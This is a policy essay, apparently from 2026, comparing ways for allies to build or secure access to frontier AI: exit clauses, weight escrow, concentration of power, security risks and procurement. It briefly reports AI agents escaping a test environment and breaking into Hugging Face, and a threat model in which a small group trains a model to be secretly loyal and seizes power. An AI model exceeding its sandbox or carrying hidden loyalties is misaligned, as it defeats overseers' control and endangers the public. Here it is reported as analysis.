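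ITER's rule that the host can never withdraw would suit an AI project well. It binds the member that pays the most and has the reactor on its territory. In a US-led AI project, the rule would bind the United States, so the United States would be the member most likely to object.

### Making it expensive to leave

Leicht's penalty for leaving early is weakest at the start. If Canada paid in proportion to its GDP, it would contribute about $45 billion of the $500 billion over four years, or $11 billion a year. If it left after one year, it would forfeit $11 billion in shares but avoid paying another $34 billion. An American offer of data centres and guaranteed access might easily be worth more than the lost shares. If it left after three years, it would forfeit $34 billion in shares to avoid paying the last $11 billion.

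The coalition could strengthen the penalty by collecting most of the money in advance. Canada would then lose nearly $45 billion whenever it left. But governments would have to borrow very large sums before they knew whether the project worked, and fewer would join.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield instead proposes a separate decision to fund each larger cluster. He compares this with CERN, which approved each of its bigger accelerators separately. A new government could stop funding the project at the next decision without breaking the agreement. But each decision would also give an outside government a chance to tempt members away.

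The better choice depends on which failure the members fear most. In a coalition without the United States, the main danger is that members will leave, so it makes sense to lock in their money. In a US-led project, the main danger to the allies comes from the United States as host. Money they cannot reclaim would make them less able to resist it, as Turkey found.

A project could combine the two approaches by making each round binding and letting members leave between rounds. At the start of a round, every member would pay its whole share into an escrow account at a neutral bank outside the host state. The bank would release the money in stages, with the last payment made only after members had working access to the new model. A member that quit mid-round would forfeit its share. If the host cut off the other members, they would get back whatever the bank had not yet released.

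#### Limits on selling shares

Leicht would also limit how soon members could take their money out. Without such limits, a government could sell its stake when the first good results came in and leave the others to pay for the next model. It might also sell to an American company as part of a wider deal with Washington. The agreement could forbid sales for several years and then give the other members the first right to buy.

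Such a rule would not stop a member from leaving if it was willing to write off its shares. It could also trap a government that had good reason to leave, for example because the others had changed the model specification to work against it. The founders could let a member sell its shares back at cost if an independent tribunal found that the others had broken the agreement.

Expulsion needs a different rule, because if the remaining members could keep an expelled state's shares, they would have a financial reason to expel it. A fair agreement would return the value of those shares, minus the cost of any damage the member had caused. Under that rule, Turkey would have owed the $108 million for new suppliers but could have recovered much of the $1.4 billion.

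### A copy of the weights on exit

A departing member that kept a copy of the weights and had enough chips could keep using the model. But Leicht expects a new model to stay at the frontier for only about three months, so a member that could not improve its copy would soon need another supplier.

An unconditional right to a copy would also encourage members to leave. A government could wait until the project had trained a frontier model, then leave with the weights and accept an American offer. It would have the best model available and no longer have to pay for the next one. To prevent this, the founders could let a member keep a copy only if the project or its host had cut off access without the required vote. A member that left by choice would have to delete its copy, although nobody could be sure that it had.

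A copy of the model weights would need to be in the member's territory before any dispute began, because a host that had decided to cut off its partners would be unlikely to send them one afterwards. The project could therefore place a sealed copy in each member state at every release, with the key split so that no member could open a copy alone. The other founders could decide together, without the host's consent, whether the host had cut off a partner.

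Even with a working copy of the model, the member would not know how to build a successor. Britain could build an atomic bomb because its scientists had worked on the American one, although it took them years to rebuild what the Americans would not share. An exit clause could let a member's engineers take home the methods they had used and bar the project from suing them. This would alarm the companies that owned the trade secrets involved, which might then refuse to show foreign engineers their best methods.

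### Which terms could bind the United States?

A state that holds most of the compute can ignore a vote, refuse to pay a refund or reject a tribunal's ruling. Its reputation would suffer somewhat, but it could keep using the models. The terms most likely to bind it are those the other members can carry out themselves, by opening a copy of the weights held on their own territory, withholding money for the next cluster, recalling their engineers or stopping the supply of chip-making equipment.

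None of these measures would undo a takeover. If the United States seized a model that gave it a decisive advantage, losing later payments would hardly matter. The allies' best protection is to have enough of their own chips from the beginning to run the model, as they would if half the compute were outside the United States.

American law could make it harder for a president to leave the project. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But since December 2023, a US law has prohibited the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law would protect an AI project from a new president, although no court has tested whether such a limit is constitutional. A later Congress could still repeal that law, or pass another that overrides the treaty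 in US courts.

#### The June 2026 order as a test

The June 2026 order made no exception for allies, not even the Five Eyes countries. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to all foreign users at the same time.

Leicht argues that Washington did not seriously consider how the order would affect allies, because its concerns were domestic. Similarly, when Congress passed the McMahon Act, it was mainly deciding who should run the American atomic programme, and Britain lost its access as a result. A close alliance may discourage a president from deliberately harming a partner, but it gives little protection if nobody in Washington considers how a decision will affect that partner.

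The June order is weaker evidence about a joint project because the allies had no treaty right to the models and owned no part of them. A founding member would at least have officials inside the project who could object immediately. But the Commerce Department could send the same kind of letter to the project's American contractor unless the law prevented it.

Congress could exempt member countries and their citizens from export controls on the project's models, much as it made an exception to its nuclear secrecy law for Britain in 1958. The allies could make this exemption a condition of their first payment. It would be a much smaller concession for the United States than handing over a copy of the weights. If Congress refused even this, the allies would have lost only time, because they would not yet have paid.

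## Would a joint project be better than companies or one state building alone?

Belfield and MacAskill have each compared an allied project with the alternatives, and both favour it. They rely on argument because nobody can yet measure the advantages. Several of these advantages depend on the project having a monopoly.

### How the advocates compare the options

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield ranks three kinds of Western project on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

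| Property | Private companies | One state | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people widely accept it as fair) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (rigorous tests before any release) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial (no harmful race) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owner | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not resolve it. They don't show how far apart the options are. Adding them up gives the allied project 10 points and the others 16 each, but this gap is less decisive than it looks. The total treats feasibility as one of seven properties, even though a project that never starts cannot be safe or peaceful. It also counts the risk of a race and the risk of conflict separately, although both depend largely on how much rivals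 fear the project.

Belfield expects the allied project to be safer partly because it would concentrate frontier training runs at one site. That would happen only in the later phases of his plan, after American companies had given up their independent work.

MacAskill's note, published by Forethought, lists arguments for and against an allied project that includes the United States.

| Compared with | For the allied project | Against it |
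|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy; more people who could leak secrets |
| Regulated companies | More likely to have a monopoly, so less racing; better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| A UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

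MacAskill calls his preference for the allied project tentative. He worries that such an arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to worse decisions, and that power would be more concentrated than under well-regulated private development.

On the UN option, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) warns that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an allied project. The survey supports this warning, but 31% is also a concern for an allied project.

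Belfield ranks companies low on safety, which looks reasonable after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. According to Uppsala University (2026), OpenAI was testing with safeguards down in an environment that failed to contain the models, and Anthropic had misconfigured its own test environments. But a joint project would need to run the same kinds of test, probably with staff from the same companies. Government oversight would help only if the overseers understood the tests well enough to spot such mistakes.

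Neither author ranks a project without the United States, so their tables say little about EFAI or the laboratory in Leicht's *The Moonshot*.

### Concentrated power

Forethought published a more sceptical paper just over a year before it published MacAskill's note. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but that this conclusion is very uncertain.

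Rival laboratories check one another, because their staff have the expertise to recognise wrongdoing at a competitor and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes each company to sell its best models, whereas a single project could reserve them for itself or the government. A single project would also have fewer outside experts watching it, so a small group could more easily train the model to be secretly loyal to them and use it to seize power.

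A single project could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Its founders could also ban it from political lobbying or investing in media companies. Forethought doubts that this would be enough, because a project that had become very powerful might ignore its own rules. Unlike a company with competitors, a monopoly could stop selling good models without losing customers to a rival.

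MacAskill and Hadshar would rely on several governments to restrain one another. They suppose that a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to agree, the chance that all four would want this would be 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%.

This calculation assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent, but political movements spread between countries. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an international turn towards authoritarianism, in which each leader has an 80% chance of wanting an autocracy. Even if each leader's overall chance stays at 20%, the chance that all four want one rises to about 2%. That is thirteen times the original figure, but still a tenth of the 20% risk with one leader.

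The number of leaders who would really have to agree matters more. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, and a host country that seized the data centres would be acting without anyone's consent. The allies lower the risk only to the extent that their vetoes, kill switches and separate chips work.

The objection about concentrating power hardly applies to a project without a monopoly. EFAI and Leicht's laboratory would each add another developer and so spread power more widely, although Leicht's could still concentrate power within its member states.

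Forethought also suggests arrangements between a monopoly and open competition. Training runs could need a central body's approval only if they would produce significantly more capable models. Or the leading project could have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If each year training compute grows fivefold and better methods triple its effect, those models would be about ten months behind. Rivals could then limit the leader's advantage without matching its spending.

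### Slow and expensive committees

Europe's AI gigafactories show how slow joint decisions can be. The Commission announced them in February 2025, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects the first to start operating in about mid-2028. That is more than three years, while the fastest developers can build the largest data centres in under two. Brookings blames disputes among member states over who hosts the computers, whose company leads and who pays.

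But some joint projects have succeeded. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to link cloud providers into a common system. Airbus had its own corporate structure and money, launch customers with binding orders, and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. It never produced a European competitor to the American cloud companies. An AI project would therefore need an organisation that can hire staff, sign contracts and be held responsible if a model is late, as Leicht's company would.

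Belfield adds that consultation can prevent bad decisions. He cites the American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the Cold War, when secrecy made it harder to check exaggerated fears about Soviet forces. This is a good argument for debating whether to race, but a weaker one for expecting several governments to choose better chips or training methods than one company would.

Delay is more dangerous without a monopoly because competitors keep training in the meantime. Leicht's laboratory would fall further behind several companies. Delay would matter less for EFAI, as long as it does long-term research and doesn't try to match the latest commercial models.

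### More members, more leaks

An allied project would give spies more people to recruit than an American one. But if it replaced several companies, spies would have fewer places to attack. Suppose four companies have equally capable models and each has an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 19%. A single joint project could therefore be more than three times as likely as any one company to have its weights stolen, and the overall risk would still be lower.

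Governments could also impose security measures that a company would struggle to introduce alone. Belfield notes that American employers cannot discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. But the government could require and help pay for strong security at several companies without merging them.

Forethought sees two further problems. A single project would be a more valuable target, so states might attack it earlier and with more resources. And if it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than they had combined.

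A project without a monopoly would not reduce the number of targets for theft. If it became a fifth developer with the same 5% risk, the chance of at least one theft would rise to about 23%. The added risk matters only if the project's weights are worth stealing, and EFAI would lose little from theft if it published its models.

### A sharper race with China

According to Forethought, China might respond to a merged Western project by merging its own AI projects, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off chips. The West could use a larger lead to pause and make its systems safer, but leaders who had persuaded voters to pay for the project in order to beat China might find it hard to pause once ahead.

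Belfield thinks a rival that cannot win must accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten force. He argues that a joint project would make agreement easier. Its members would already have to tell one another when a training run starts, how long it lasts, and what data and how much compute it uses. They could share some of this information with China, along with redacted risk assessments and test results. A single government could more easily hide a training run.

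The members would first have to agree on what to share, and China might suspect that the redactions hid the most important results. Still, an allied project would reassure China more than a secret American one. A UN-led project that included China would reassure it even more, though the United States might not accept one.

Rival blocs are already forming even without a joint laboratory. Brookings reports that China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. The draft warns that membership in Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not known whether the department sent it.

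The draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a laboratory built by middle powers. Such a laboratory would give China little reason to speed up, because China's main competitors would still be American companies. The laboratory's members would have more to fear from American retaliation.

### Trading data centres and factories for access

Allies could also bargain for access to American models or invest in the companies that make them. The Trump administration has moved towards such bargains. As Leicht explains in *Forging a Pax Silica*, the administration offers allies American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for access to their chip-making, minerals and advanced manufacturing.

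Leicht prefers this kind of deal to a joint project and calls the exchange of data-centre sites for guaranteed access "compute-for-access". He told 80,000 Hours that the terms should be at least as good as those commercial customers in the United States get.

Leicht's "Alliance Engine" essay of 2026 adds industry to the bargain. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who opposes the plan, summarises it in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Substack, October 2026). By her account, American companies would supply the models, and European manufacturers would supply data and expertise. Governments would subsidise joint ventures and relax rules on industrial data. Europe would share in the growth, and the Americans would keep their promises because they needed European factories and data-centre sites.

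Caffarra calls this "vassalage with a bow on top". In a second article, *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that the profits from a partnership go to whichever side has better alternatives. A manufacturer that built its factory around one American model would have few alternatives. It would also have to give the model its trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and correspondence for the model to work. As a precedent, she cites European businesses that expected fair terms from app stores, when there were two stores and two million apps.

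Economists call this a hold-up problem. A carmaker can choose between suppliers before signing, but after spending years adapting its machines and retraining its staff, it may accept a higher price because switching would cost even more. Leicht is right that the AI company would also lose if the relationship broke down, but it could have hundreds of other industrial customers, while the carmaker might have only one working system.

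The danger is smaller if the manufacturer keeps a second model ready. Caffarra points out that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with American ones and that European companies have started to use them. If those models are good enough for a factory, they strengthen Europe's position in the negotiations Caffarra wants it to avoid. If they are not, Europe would lose a lot by refusing American models while it built its own AI infrastructure, as she recommends.

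The US government is a separate problem, because an American company that depends on European factories has a reason to lobby against export controls but cannot overrule them. The EU's agreement with Anthropic in June did not protect it from the Commerce Department, and the EU got access to the company's most powerful model only three months later (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes plans to extend access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw it.

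### Buying together

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share only the parts of AI development that need great scale, which could include some large training runs. Each country would control its own applications. The group would concentrate on areas such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where governments care who operates a system and under whose laws. American companies are less dominant in these areas, although China is strong in robotics.

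Governments would commit a fixed share of certain budgets to the group's products for several years and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. A company could borrow against the promised orders to build its product, much as Airbus could with its launch orders, and use operational data from early customers to improve it.

EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1% of that, the orders would be worth €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for all seven gigafactories. The money would come from existing budgets, so the EU would not need new taxes or joint borrowing. But trade and procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, and governments would have to justify many of the contracts on security grounds.

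The plan would be an expensive substitute for a joint laboratory. Brookings thinks a credible effort would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes could probably provide only tens of billions. The plan would still depend on American chips. Noetra, the Japanese robotics venture that Brookings wants to build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

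### Mixing suppliers

The cheapest option is to avoid relying on one model. Many companies already use software that sends simple tasks to a cheap model and difficult ones to a frontier model. Res Publica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe’s Sovereignty Conundrum* suggests adapting this software to switch to another model when one becomes unavailable. At a conference in Paris in June, Siemens, Renault and Orange discussed using American, Chinese and European models for this purpose.

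Cost savings make this attractive even without a crisis. Res Publica cites a 2024 study at the University of California, Berkeley, in which such routing cut costs by more than 85% on general tasks, with a 5% loss in performance. On hard reasoning problems, it cut costs by 35% to 45%. The study does not show how well a hospital or power company would cope if it suddenly lost its main model, so users would have to rehearse switching to another.

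A company that had prepared to switch from Fable 5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have lost little in June. If the order had covered every American model, the company would have had to choose between European models, which trail in cybersecurity, and Chinese models, which it might not trust with sensitive work. The German Marshall Fund says Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, so this option is also weakest for defending critical software.

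A "buy European" rule has a similar weakness. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require the most sensitive public services to use European systems. Res Publica warns that if European models stay behind in cybersecurity, those services would be safe from an American cut-off but less able to resist hackers.

### What each option assumes

The choice depends on how far the best models stay ahead of the rest and how far allies can rely on Washington.

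| Option | Lead of the best models | Reliability of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| US-led joint project | Large enough to justify sharing control | Will keep a treaty, at least while the allies have leverage |
| Frontier project without the US | Large and lasting, so second-best models will not do | Too unreliable for access, but will still allow chip sales |
| Leicht's access and industry deals | Large enough that allies need the best models | Will keep bargains that also benefit American companies |
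| Caffarra's independent infrastructure | Small enough for Europe to manage with other models | Europe should not depend on it |
| Brookings' pooled procurement | Less important in industry than data, reliability and control | Useful partner, but may use dependence as pressure |
| Supplier mixing | Small enough for a substitute to do most tasks | May block some models, but probably not all at once |

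The United States has an interest in looking reliable. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American influence will last only while American models are clearly better and allies trust the terms enough to keep using them. It expects broad access to ordinary models and selective access to the best ones. Most businesses could accept this, but agencies that defend critical networks need the models Washington is most likely to withhold.

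The lead of the best models may also be growing even if it stays the same in months. If development as a whole has sped up as much as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, each month of lag now represents about twice as much progress as it did in 2024. That would make substitutes less useful and strengthen the case for a frontier project, but it would also make the frontier harder to reach.

Countries can buy from several suppliers and pool their procurement now without ruling out a joint project later. A factory that can switch between models could adopt the project's model when it arrived, and pooled procurement would give the project its first customers. Deep integration with one American supplier would make both switching and pooled procurement harder.
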